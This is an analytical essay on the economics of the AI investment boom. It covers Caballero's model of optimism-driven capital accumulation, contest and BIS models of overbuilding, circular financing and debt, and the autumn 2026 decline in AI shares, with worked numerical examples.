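All of this depends on owners wanting to hold more wealth as they get richer. If θ were zero, the payout they need would be the same at every level of capital, and the economy would normally have only one steady state. Caballero bases the assumption on research showing that richer households spend a smaller share of any extra income.

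### Why rational investors stay at the low state

Suppose investors at the low state realize that the high state exists and bid q up from 1.13 to 1.16 to get there. Capital begins to grow, but at the new price a buyer earns 9.11 ÷ 1.16 = 7.9% a year before depreciation and 2.9% after it, slightly less than the 3.0% that owners were earning. Owners also have to cut their consumption by about 35% to fund the construction, and people who have cut back that far want a higher return before they will save more.

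Only a further rise in prices could make up the difference. But a higher q lowers the payout yield again and takes more from consumption, until owners have nothing left to consume. Capital gains do not help pay for construction, because they raise owners' measured wealth without producing goods. Investors who foresee this will not bid the price up in the first place.

A rational price path to the high state begins only at the threshold, where capital is 1.28, so an economy that starts at 1.15 cannot follow it. In the coordination models described earlier, companies can reach the better outcome if they all expect it, but here they cannot get from 1.15 to the high state just by sharing a correct understanding of it.

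Caballero proves that the economy moves away from the middle state for any admissible values. His claim that the path to the high state goes back no further than the middle state is partly an assumption, which he checked by computer for his example.

### The race between belief and capital

The missing push comes from a mistake. Investors believe that capital earns x percentage points a year more than it really does. They pay more for it, q rises, and companies build. At the low state, x has to be at least 0.29 points to make the journey possible. Once companies are using AI, the requirement falls as capital accumulates:

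required belief = θ × (payout − q × δ) × (1.28 − capital).

The payout here is 0.089 and q is 1.13. With capital at 1.19, the formula gives a requirement of 0.0324 × 0.09, or 0.29 percentage points. With capital at 1.25, the requirement is 0.10 percentage points. At the threshold it is zero, so the economy would continue to the high state even if investors saw the truth.

Meanwhile, the evidence keeps failing to confirm the belief. Investors revise it downward, but each new observation counts for less as the evidence piles up, so the belief fades more and more slowly:

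x(t) = x0 ÷ (1 + h0 × t).

Here x0 is the initial belief, t is the time in years, and h0 is the initial learning rate, which equals the variance of the investors' initial estimate divided by the noise in the evidence. Investors whose initial estimate has twice the standard deviation therefore learn four times as fast.

| Years | 6% belief, learning rate 0.5 | 4% belief, learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
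| 0 | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 8 | 1.2% | 2.2% |

The belief that starts weaker fades more slowly, so it is the stronger of the two within a year and a half. If investment rises roughly in proportion to belief, the two have had about the same total effect by year four. After ten years, the more persistent one has had almost 30% more. If an economy still needed a belief of 2.5% in year four to keep the boom going, only the more persistent one would be strong enough. Caballero concludes in the June version that persistence matters as much as size.

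In his own example, the boom succeeds with a learning rate of 0.05 and fails with a learning rate of 1, though the belief starts at 5% in both cases. In the failed case, the belief takes about 16 years to fall to 0.29 points, so it stays above the minimum for all that time. The boom fails because a weak belief raises q so little that capital hardly grows. Even with strong beliefs, capital can grow only so fast, because owners' consumption can't fall below zero. In the example, this limits capital growth to about 2.5% a year, so going from 1.15 to 1.28 takes at least four years.

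AI investors may not have that long, because companies report their revenue and spending every quarter. But a few quarters of revenue are noisy evidence of what a data center will earn over its whole life, and noise slows learning. Nobody has estimated h0 for AI investors, but researchers could do so by asking the same investors for their long-term return forecasts every quarter and measuring how much they revise them after disappointing results.

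### The capital can last, but the peak price cannot

All three steady states have the same q of 1.13. The high state has more capital, but each unit costs no more than before, so a price above that level is always temporary. Caballero argued in June that speculation validates the expectation of reaching the high state, but not the high price of capital along the way.

If belief lasts until capital passes the threshold, the price drifts down as the remaining optimism fades, and capital keeps growing toward 1.53. If belief fades before then, the price drops suddenly to the path that leads back to the low state. Prices fall in both cases, so the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 does not by itself show that the boom has failed.

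A failed boom also leaves capital behind, but only for a while. Suppose the boom ends when capital is 1.25. If owners stopped investing, depreciation of 5% a year would bring capital back to 1.15 in less than two years. In the model, owners continue to replace some of the capital that wears out, so the decline takes longer.

The owners bear the losses from the mistake. They consume less during the boom, earn less than they expected, and then see prices fall. If optimism is extreme, these losses can exceed their gains from the high state. Wages in the model never fall below their starting level, even after a failed boom, but this depends on the strong assumption that companies always add ordinary capital along with AI. The model also has only one kind of worker and no unemployment, so it cannot show what happens to people whose jobs AI takes over.

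### From self-fulfilling belief to temporary error

Caballero's argument was different in the first draft, from December 2025. He wrote that self-fulfilling expectations determine whether the economy reaches the low or high outcome. If investors were all optimistic, q would jump, investment would follow, and interest rates would eventually fall far enough to justify the prices. Investors were therefore not mistaken, and he wrote that high valuations were "not a symptom of irrational exuberance". A loss of confidence could also be self-fulfilling and return the economy to the low state.

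Many readers know this version. *You gotta’ believe!* (2026), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted its abstract in February, including the phrase "rational but fragile". Caballero's May 2026 draft kept the same mechanism, though he called it a "possibility argument" and did not claim that current AI prices were fully rational.

In June he reversed the central result. Rational investors now stay at the low state, and the economy can leave it only through a temporary overvaluation. The result probably changed because he models saving differently. In the May draft, the return that owners require depends directly on their current wealth. A jump in share prices makes them richer, so they immediately accept a lower return, which helps justify the jump. In the June version, owners have to give up consumption to pay for construction, so the boom raises interest rates.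 Rates fall below their old level only after the new capital is in place.

Later changes were smaller. Caballero's abstract of 24 June says that "a price bubble can have a permanent real legacy", while the July version refers to an optimistic valuation. In July he also noted that investors need not have been foolish, since they may have had reasonable hopes for a new technology that turned out badly. His abstract on the National Bureau of Economic Research website in November 2026 says that optimism must be large enough and last long enough.

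In the early drafts of Caballero's paper, optimism about returns comes true because investors share it. In the version since June, that belief is false throughout, and the boom can make only a forecast about the amount of capital come true. Anyone who cites the paper as proof that optimism about AI justifies itself is probably relying on a result that Caballero has replaced.

### How easily the high state disappears

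Caballero says his figures are illustrative and that he did not fit them to data. Small changes to the example show how little can be concluded from them. Each change below holds everything else fixed.

| Change to the example | State that disappears |
|---|---|
| Depreciation rises from 5% to 5.2% a year | High |
| Financing costs rise by 0.2 percentage points | High |
| Each unit of AI capital does 7% less work | High |
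| Each unit of AI capital does 5% more work | Low |
| Depreciation falls from 5% to 4.8% a year | Low |

In the May draft, obsolescence works like extra depreciation, because capital has to earn back its cost before something better replaces it. Government deficits and higher borrowing spreads raise the return that capital must earn. Any of these can remove the high state, and then optimism cannot produce lasting capital. If AI is productive enough, the low state disappears instead. The economy then moves to the high state even if investors make no mistake, and the boom affects only how fast it gets there.

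Part of this sensitivity comes from the example's low limit on AI capital. With depreciation at 5.2%, raising that limit from 0.167 to 0.19 restores the high state. But once depreciation is above about 7.4%, no amount of AI capital is enough to restore it.

Financing costs are a smaller threat to the high state than they might appear from the table. The May draft cites a data center project for which Meta's partners paid at least one percentage point more in interest than Meta pays on comparable debt. But the model applies such a premium to all capital, and AI makes up only 11% of capital in the high state. A one-point premium on AI borrowing alone therefore averages about 0.1 points across all capital, half of what would remove the high state.

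### Chips wear out too quickly

Obsolescence is a more serious problem. The model applies a single depreciation rate of 5% to all capital, which is far too low for AI chips. Wachter and Wachter used 25% for the AI sector. If AI capital in the high state lost 25% a year and everything else lost 5%, the average would be 0.11 × 25 + 0.89 × 5 = 7.2%, and the high state would no longer exist. Adding more AI capacity would not restore it, because a larger share of chips would soon push the average above 7.4%.

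Fast depreciation also weakens the saving effect that makes the high state possible. The interest rate is about half a percentage point lower in the high state than in the low state. For capital that loses 5% of its value a year, such as a building, this cuts the yearly cost of holding it by 6%, from about 8.0% of its value to 7.6%. For chips that lose 25% a year, it cuts the cost by less than 2%.

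Given this calculation, Caballero's example is not evidence that the AI boom will leave lasting capital. Lasting capital may still be possible, because a more productive technology could support a high state at these rates.

Buildings and power equipment last longer than chips. Suppose the $30 billion of computing hardware in Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data center loses 25% of its value a year, and the other $14 billion loses 5%. After six years without replacement, the hardware is worth about $5 billion and the rest about $10 billion, together roughly a third of the original investment. A company restarting then could save money and construction time by reusing the site and its power supply, but it would have to buy nearly all of its compute again.

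This makes it misleading to compare AI with earlier booms only by the size of the spending. The May draft cites estimates of average yearly investment as a share of GDP: 2.8% for planned American AI infrastructure, 2.4% for railroads, 1.6% for interstate highways, 1.1% for electrification and 0.8% for telecom networks. The AI share is the largest, but much less of what the money buys will last.

### The size of the push

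The model also describes a whole economy, and a boom in one industry may be too small to move it. In the example, going from the low state to the threshold takes extra capital worth about 41% of one year's output. The planned American AI investment, at 2.8% of GDP a year for seven years, would add up to about 20%, less than half of what is needed, even if none of it wore out. Because the example is not fitted to data, reaching the real threshold could take much more or much less capital, or there might be no threshold.

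Interest rates could provide a better test, but the existing evidence is ambiguous. The model implies high rates during the boom and low rates afterwards. Caballero regards the fall in long-term bond yields that Andrews and Farboodi found as consistent with the later low rates, but saving by wealthy owners is only one of several possible explanations. Because the model allows for both high and low rates, a move in either direction can seem to support it. The evidence would be stronger if short-term real rates rose with AI investment while long-term rates fell, and if data showed that owners of AI companies save most of their gains.

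The owners in Caballero's model also all share one belief and pay for construction by consuming less. Real AI companies borrow, and lenders can demand repayment before a project has earned anything. A fall in prices could therefore stop construction earlier than it does in the model. This would make the race harder to win, but the model does not include debt, so it cannot be used to estimate the effect.

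### Deployed capital and frontier capability

The model holds AI's productivity, γ, fixed throughout the boom, so spending adds AI workers but never makes them better. It has no frontier labs, experiments or training runs through which spending could lead to progress. In the example, if the boom made each unit of AI capital 5% more productive, the low state would disappear, and the economy would keep growing toward the high state even if investors lost their optimism. Caballero does not model this possibility, and its plausibility depends on estimates of how much AI improves with more compute.

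A successful boom fulfills a forecast about capital in use, so an economy could reach the high state by installing today's AI in every office, even if no system ever matched human experts. A dangerous capability could also arrive while the economy is still far below the threshold, because a frontier lab needs only a small part of the economy's capital to train its best model.

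## Estimating how much competition adds to overbuilding

The investors in Caballero's model build too much because they share a mistaken belief, but competition can lead companies to overbuild even when each one's forecast is reasonable. A company that wins customers from its rivals by building more has a reason to add capacity even if the industry as a whole earns little from it. Its rivals have the same reason, so together they can build too much.

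### A contest for $1 trillion

Suppose four equal companies compete for a prize of $1 trillion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If a company spends x and its three rivals together spend y, then in billions of dollars

expected profit = 1,000 × x ÷ (x + y) − x.

The company raises x until one more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when 1,000 × y ÷ (x + y)² = 1. All four companies are alike, so y = 3x, and each spends $187.5 billion. For any number of equal companies, n, the result is

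total spending = prize × (n − 1) ÷ n.

The four companies therefore spend a total of $750 billion. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, and that chance is worth $250 billion, so each expects a profit of $62.5 billion. If all four halved their budgets, their chances would stay the same and each would expect a profit of $156 billion. But any one of them could then do better by spending more than the others, so the smaller budgets wouldn't last.

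Now suppose all the companies overestimate the prize by half. Four companies spend $1,125 billion on a prize worth $1,000 billion.

| Companies | Total spending with a correct forecast, $ billions | Total spending with a 50% overestimate, $ billions | Combined profit after the overestimate, $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 750 | 250 |
| 3 | 667 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 750 | 1,125 | −125 |
| 8 | 875 | 1,313 | −313 |

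Optimism and rivalry amplify each other's effects. Two companies that overestimate the prize by 50% can still make a combined profit, but eight companies that make the same error lose $313 billion.

The optimism has to be shared to raise total spending much. If only one of the four companies overestimates the prize and the others know it, the total rises just 9%, to $818 billion. The optimist spends $372 billion, and each of the others cuts its budget from $188 billion to $149 billion because each dollar now buys a smaller chance of winning. So a simple contest doesn't explain why one confident company would lead its rivals to spend more. They might do so if they took its budget as evidence that the prize is larger than they thought, as in Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's model.

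The size of the prize depends on whether a few companies will end up with most of the profits from AI. Evidence from the OECD suggests that leads don't last. The number of developers whose models offer the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically kept that position for only a few months. With eight contestants instead of two, companies spend 88% of the prize instead of 50%. But if short leads cut the prize to $400 billion, eight companies would spend only $350 billion. Executives may still budget for a larger prize if they expect one of these leads to become permanent.

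### The BIS model

In this example the prize stays the same no matter how much the companies build, so nearly all the spending is waste. Real data centers also produce something useful. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) compares what companies invest with what the technology returns to society. It is a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. In its model, companies compete for a few dominant positions and can borrow or use circular financing to invest early.

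Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's values using company accounts and disclosed deals. Under what he calls a conservative baseline, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, so about a third of their spending is excess. Where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra purchases, they invest about three times the efficient amount, and about two-thirds is excess. Wachter and Wachter reported a forecast of $755 billion in spending by five hyperscalers in 2026, of which the excess would be roughly $250 billion in the first case or $500 billion in the second. These figures are rough because the model's ratio doesn't describe any particular year.

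The race to commit early makes a bust more likely. Suppose two companies can each build a $100 billion data center now, or wait a year to find out whether demand is strong. The chance of strong demand is 60%. If both build now, each data center returns $140 billion when demand is strong and $50 billion when it is weak. If only one builds now, its head start raises its return under strong demand to $180 billion, and the other company can at best break even. If both wait, they build only if demand is strong, and each data center returns $140 billion. The table gives the first company's expected profit in billions of dollars.

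| | Rival waits | Rival builds now |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds now | 28 | 4 |
| Company waits | 24 | 0 |

Building now is better whatever the rival does, so both build and expect $4 billion each. If both waited, they would expect $24 billion each and would not risk owning unwanted data centers. By building early, they accept a 40% chance that both lose $50 billion each, even though neither has misjudged demand.

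Debt makes such losses larger. AI chips are of little use outside AI, so a company that has to sell them in a bust must sell mostly to other AI companies, which are probably short of money too. Suppose it needs $20 billion to repay lenders. If chips sell for 60% of their original price, it has to sell chips it bought for $33 billion. If many companies are selling and the price falls to 30%, it has to sell chips it bought for $67 billion, and those sales push the price down further. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that losses from such fire sales grow with debt, and that larger booms end in deeper busts.

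His network analysis follows how trouble at one company could spread to others through their financial ties. The danger is greater when those ties are concentrated in a few companies. CoreWeave's ties show how this could happen. According to Chicago Policy Review's *The Fragile Foundations of the AI Economy*, the company owes $34 billion in lease payments through 2028 and gets as much as 70% of its revenue from Microsoft. Nvidia sells it chips and owns a stake in it. If Microsoft rented much less computing capacity, CoreWeave could struggle to pay its landlords, and Nvidia could lose a customer and part of its investment.

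In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, a bust is not certain because companies can sustain the boom if AI turns out to be very productive. Hsiao (2026) nonetheless headlined a trade-press account of the paper *The AI investment race is building its own bust, BIS paper warns*. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the same model to compare a case in which AI earns its full expected revenue with one in which its productivity is half as high and some financing deals unravel, for total commitments of about $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion over 2025–2030. As spending rises, the industry's surplus shrinks, and it could become negative in the second case. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five hyperscalers alone would spend about $2.2 trillion by the end of 2027.

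### Efficient for companies or for everyone

Investment is efficient when the last dollar spent brings exactly one dollar of benefit, so the efficient level depends on whose benefits count. Suppose the price of a unit of compute, in dollars, is 120 minus the number of units available, and each unit costs $20 to supply. Each of four companies supplies the amount that maximizes its own profit, given what the others supply.

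| | Units | Price | Companies' profit | Users' gain beyond what they pay | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the companies together | 50 | $70 | $2,500 | $1,250 | $3,750 |
| What four competitors supply | 80 | $40 | $1,600 | $3,200 | $4,800 |
| Best for companies and users together | 100 | $20 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The four competitors supply 80 units, which is 1.6 times what would be best for them as a group but only 0.8 times what would be best once users' gains are included. Whether they are overbuilding therefore depends on whether those gains count. Rungcharoenkitkul compares investment with the social returns from AI, but the surplus in the BIS annual report is revenue minus capital spending and debt payments, which leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price they pay. Anyone applying the figure of 1.5 to a policy question should first check how far it includes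 those gains.

Users' gains are the best argument that companies aren't overbuilding. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) puts the median estimate of AI's effect on productivity growth at about half a percentage point a year. Ten years of that would leave output about 5% higher. The paper estimates that AI investment has reached about 1% of GDP a year in the most exposed economies, so the benefits could easily exceed the cost. But the productivity estimates vary widely, and a large total benefit doesn't prove that the last data center was worth building, because companies might have achieved most of the gain with a third less capacity.

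In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (2026), Rungcharoenkitkul argues that large-scale automation could also shrink AI companies' consumer market, because workers who lose income buy less. In the BIS report's version of this scenario, economic growth rises at first but later falls below its historical trend.

Full data centers don't show whether companies have built too much. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called growing demand for AI structural rather than speculative. Amazon's customers have reserved most of its 2027 capacity. In the table, too, customers use all 80 units at a price of $40. To judge overbuilding, one also needs to know how much the last units are worth to users and how much of the revenue from those units would otherwise have gone to a rival.

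Elastic demand reduces overbuilding because new capacity mostly brings in new business. Suppose a company adds capacity equal to 10% of the market's total. For customers to use all of it, the price has to fall by about 2% if the elasticity is 5, but by about 8% if it is 1.25.

| Elasticity of demand | Company's extra revenue | New revenue for the industry | Revenue taken from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
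| 5 | $9.3 billion | $7.8 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 1.25 | $7.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $6.0 billion |

The company's own gain is similar in both cases. But when demand is less elastic, more than 80% of that gain comes from its rivals, who have the same reason to build. A cloud company could estimate the elasticity by offering lower prices to randomly chosen customers and measuring how much more compute they use. The trial would have to run for months because customers need time to find new uses for AI.

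Ordinary investment tests miss this effect because they count only one company's revenue. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives such a test:

AI revenue ≥ capital spending ÷ useful life + operating costs + cost of capital × invested capital.

A $100 billion data center that lasts five years, costs $8 billion a year to run and has to earn 10% on its capital needs 20 + 8 + 10 = $38 billion a year in revenue. If the equipment lasts only three years, it needs about $51 billion a year. Revenue of $40 billion a year would be enough with a five-year life, but if $25 billion of that came from rivals, the industry would gain only $15 billion in revenue for a cost of $38 billion. The paper describes some of the hyperscalers' spending as defensive, meant to keep customers and partnerships with AI labs.

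If optimism and competition multiply in Rungcharoenkitkul's model as they do in the simple contest, a modest forecasting error could add a lot to the overbuilding. In Wachter and Wachter's model, each 1% rise in expected productivity raises desired capital by 0.8% to 0.95%, so a 50% overestimate of productivity would raise investment by 38% to 47%. Competition would multiply that higher level of investment by 1.5, bringing it to 2.1 to 2.2 times the efficient amount. Nobody has tested this combination on data, and overly cautious executives would lower the ratio.

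The efficient level in these calculations leaves out the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Suppose each unit in the market for compute above also imposes an expected harm of $20 on the public. The best total then falls from 100 units to 80, which is what the four competitors supply. If the harm is $40, the best total is 60 units, and the competitors supply a third more than that. The harm per unit surely varies, because a chip used to answer customers' questions adds less to this risk than one used to train a new frontier model. Competition can also lead labs to favor speed over safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates this effect from labs' failure to count the risk they impose on others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that with enough competitors, companies race even when reaching general AI has a negative expected value for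 them.

### Amazon's investment in Anthropic

Circular financing helps companies commit early because the supplier provides some of the money its customer spends. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes one such arrangement. Amazon first invested in Anthropic in September 2023 and received a stake. Anthropic committed to buying Amazon's Trainium chips and also pays Amazon's cloud business for the computing it uses to train models.

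The arrangement can also raise the value of Amazon's stake. The investment lets Anthropic pay for larger training runs, and the higher costs help justify a higher valuation when it next raises money. The paper puts Anthropic's valuation at $4.1 billion in April 2022, $15 billion after Amazon's first investment and $18.5 billion in February 2024. Better models and growing sales could also explain much of the increase.

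Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends $8 billion of it on the cloud company's services. If those services cost $5 billion to provide, the cloud company reports $8 billion of revenue and $3 billion of operating profit. Subtracting that profit from the investment, it has paid a net $7 billion for a $10 billion stake. If investors treat the $8 billion as evidence of independent demand, they may support more building than outside customers will pay for.

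*The End of the Foundation Model Era* points out that a conventional venture investor would press a young company to spend less on infrastructure. A cloud company that both invests in the young company and supplies its infrastructure has less reason to do so, which removes one check on overbuilding. The BIS reports that circular deals make up a sizable share of the AI industry's financing and expected revenue. It adds that companies disclose few of the terms and that some may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender.

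Some of the demand is real even when the financing is circular. By early 2026, Anthropic's $30 billion of annualized revenue could cover a large part of its spending on compute. Analysts could measure how much a lab's demand depends on outside financing by comparing its purchases from its investors with its revenue from unrelated customers. If a lab buys $20 billion of compute and those customers pay it $12 billion, at least $8 billion has to come from investors or lenders. A supplier's sales look safer when that gap is shrinking.

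### From cash flow to debt

AI companies' bond sales rose from $79 billion in 2023 to $243 billion in 2025, or from about 4% to about 8% of all bonds issued by non-financial companies, according to Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues. The Spectator Australia cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $570 billion for 2026. In *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, Lichtenberg (2026) puts AI companies' share at nearly half of all investment-grade bonds. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because Lichtenberg's leaves out bonds with lower credit ratings and comes from a later period.

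Private lenders have also become more exposed. The BIS report shows that direct lending funds have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios.

Debt can encourage overbuilding as well as deepen a bust. In the example with two data centers, a company that builds now with its own money expects a profit of $4 billion when its rival also builds. Suppose it instead sets up a separate business that borrows $70 billion of the $100 billion cost. If demand is weak, the data center returns $50 billion, which all goes to the lenders, so they lose $20 billion and the owners lose their $30 billion. Before interest, the owners' expected profit is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 30 = $12 billion. The extra $8 billion is the lenders' expected loss.

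Lenders who understood the risk would charge enough interest to get that $8 billion back, and the owners would have no added reason to build. But Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees found that AI firms and other borrowers pay similar margins, which suggests that some private lenders may be subsidizing risky projects without knowing it. This mainly concerns neoclouds and businesses that own a single project, because a company like Alphabet can repay its debts from other profits. The subsidy shrinks if lenders demand more for the risk, as some did in late 2026.

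Long-term contracts protect the companies that build data centers, but often by moving the risk to someone else. If a lab has promised to rent a data center for ten years, the data center's owner is safe only as long as the lab can pay. Hyperscalers also rent from outside developers on long leases, but the BIS notes that these leases contain exit clauses. If a hyperscaler leaves early, the developer and its lenders have to find another tenant. Shortages of power and chips can add to the risk by leading companies to sign long supply contracts, which they still have to pay for if demand is lower than expected.

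The harm from overbuilding depends partly on who financed it. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that a bubble in a new technology can bring real benefits when shareholders pay for it, and that policymakers have little reason to worry unless it relies on bank credit or encourages risk-taking elsewhere. Shareholders can lose a great deal without anyone having to sell equipment. This argument was more convincing when hyperscalers paid for nearly everything with their own cash.

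Through mid-2025, the boom also looked moderate by historical standards. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees calculated in January 2026 that, relative to GDP, the rise in American AI investment was similar in size to the shale oil boom of the 2010s and half as large as the dot-com boom. Booms in Japanese commercial property and Australian mining were more than five times as large. Their figures for AI end before 2026, when the five hyperscalers were on course to double their capital spending. Even a moderate boom can do damage. In their comparison, the sharpest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, which was one of the smaller ones.

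## Reading the autumn 2026 fall in AI shares

AI shares lost much of their value between early October and early December 2026 while AI models kept improving, so the period is a useful test of whether investors' optimism drives spending. If companies build because investors are optimistic, they should cut their plans when investors lose confidence. If they keep building, they may be acting on their own beliefs or just completing projects they can't easily cancel. Share prices alone can't settle this, since in Caballero's model they fall after a boom even when the capital lasts.

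### From Shanghai to New York

Shares fell first in China. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that the STAR 50, a technology-heavy Chinese index, had dropped about 40% from its midyear peak by late October, a loss of roughly $480 billion.

Credit was also tightening. US interest rates rose late in the summer, and companies worldwide issued $23 billion of AI debt in September, down from $113 billion in June, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. By mid-October, one CoreWeave bond was yielding more than 15%.

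The Nasdaq Composite, an American index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on October 6. Later that month it fell 2.58% in one day, its steepest drop since June, after companies updated their capex plans, according to The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026). On October 30 it fell more than 3.5%, which Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026) links to worries about whether the investments would pay off.

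The worst day was November 5, two days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Nasdaq lost 5.5% and ended almost 12% below its record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). An index of chip companies fell 12%. The neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius fell 10% and 15%, and both had lost at least half their value since October 6. Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2.2% each.

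*Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares gained 30.8% within a week around its November results, but the recovery was not general. The website 24/7 Wall St. calculated that the chip index lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, and by December 4 the Nasdaq was slightly below its November 5 close. Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

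### Higher forecasts for hyperscalers, lower for neoclouds

Expected spending by the largest companies rose over the same period. In August, S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) put capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $5.3 trillion for 2026–2030. S&P's figure in early December was $5.8 trillion, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). Both numbers come from stock analysts' forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence of what the companies have decided.

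The forecast for neoclouds, by contrast, fell. *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, now expects them to spend $754.8 billion in 2027–2030. The article gives the previous forecast as $1.27 trillion, which fits the reported cut of about 40%. 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026) describes the group more broadly, as neoclouds and data center developers, so anyone using the number should check which companies Bloomberg includes.

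The two revisions are almost the same size, $500 billion up and about $515 billion down. But they cover different years and come from different forecasters, so they don't show that total spending will stay the same. Their timing differs too. S&P compared August with November, and analysts had already raised many of their capex forecasts by late October, before the worst of the sell-off. Bloomberg Intelligence published its cut in December.

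Bloomberg Intelligence's own forecasts allow a fairer comparison. Along with the 40% cut for neoclouds, it lowered its forecast for Microsoft's data center spending by 11% and Amazon's by 2%. On this evidence, hyperscalers' plans are also sensitive to the autumn's events, but much less so than neoclouds' plans.

### Who can build without investors

A hyperscaler can put profits from advertising, software or retail into data centers, while a neocloud needs lenders or new shareholders first.

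The price of insurance against default shows how worried CoreWeave's lenders were. On November 5, insuring its debt for five years cost a record 12.68% of the insured amount per year. If lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, a common assumption, then

chance of default within five years = 1 − e^(−0.1268 × 5 ÷ 0.6) = 65%.

The same calculation gives 12% for Intel, whose insurance cost 1.5% a year. These figures probably overstate the real chances, because sellers of the insurance also want payment for taking the risk.

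Expensive credit makes fewer projects worthwhile. In the earlier example of a $100 billion data center that lasts five years, raising the cost of capital from 10% to 15% increases the revenue it needs from $38 billion a year to $43 billion. A neocloud with eager customers might still earn that much, but raising enough money at any price could be harder. Nebius's chief executive said the company had raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needs for 5 gigawatts of planned capacity. The remaining $200 billion is almost nine times what all AI companies borrowed in September.

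Neoclouds can still raise some money, however. On December 7, the day the Bloomberg forecast pushed their shares down, CoreWeave announced that the trading firm Jane Street would invest another $3 billion in it. Investors seem to be choosing among borrowers rather than refusing them all.

Hyperscalers also depend on investors more than their profits suggest. After the October results, analysts raised their forecasts of the five companies' capex for 2026–2028 by $189 billion, but raised their forecasts of operating cash flow by only $102 billion. They now expect capex to exceed operating cash flow over those three years.

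| Forecast of the five companies' combined net debt | Made in August | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $231 billion | $311 billion |
| 2028 | $141 billion | $285 billion |

In August, analysts expected the companies to pay off a large part of this debt in 2028. They now expect most of it to remain. EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) reports that an S&P Global Ratings executive warned in October that the largest hyperscalers may have more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows. These companies still need to borrow, and they can keep building after investors lose confidence because lenders continue to trust them.

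The hyperscalers are also exposed through their customers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have $2.5 trillion of contracted future revenue, and about 40% of it, $998 billion, comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both labs lose money. If investors stopped funding them, the hyperscalers could lose orders even if their own finances were sound. Neoclouds have the same problem. Gibson (2026), in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure*, reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026. Parekh notes that Anthropic can leave the Nscale deal if a major project in West Virginia is late.

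Access to cash doesn't explain every revision. Microsoft, unlike Amazon, still covered its third-quarter capital spending with cash from its operations, yet Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast for Microsoft by far more than its forecast for Amazon. Alibaba is a large, established company, but it too said it might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers after Chinese AI shares fell.

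### What a slowdown in 2028 would mean

Most banks expect hyperscalers to keep increasing their spending in 2027 and the slowdown to come in 2028. *算力狂欢的"倒计时"，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) collects several of their forecasts, which the table combines with Bloomberg Intelligence's.

| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | AI capex nearly doubles to $1.4 trillion | Quarterly growth slows sharply, possibly to zero, by early in the year |
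| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscaler capex rises 50% to $1.2 trillion | – |
| Entext | Growth slows to about 25% | – |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | About 40% growth, including neoclouds | High single-digit growth |
| Morgan Stanley | – | 12% growth for cloud companies |
| Capital Economics | – | AI investment falls about 10% |

Even the lowest 2028 forecast is far from a collapse in spending. Goldman's figures imply spending of $800 billion in 2026 and $1,200 billion in 2027. A 10% fall would bring it to $1,080 billion in 2028, still 35% more than in 2026. By comparison, yearly investment ends up at $441 billion in Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario. The stock of working chips would also keep growing in 2028 as long as companies bought more than they needed to replace old ones.

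Share prices can fall a lot while spending still grows. Suppose a chip maker's share price is proportional to its expected 2028 sales, and those sales are proportional to capex. If investors first expect capex to grow 50% that year and then lower their forecast to 12%, expected sales and the share price both fall by 1 − 1.12 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 25%. The chip index lost about as much in October and November. The match is a coincidence, but the example shows that the drop in chip shares is no evidence that investors expect capex to shrink.

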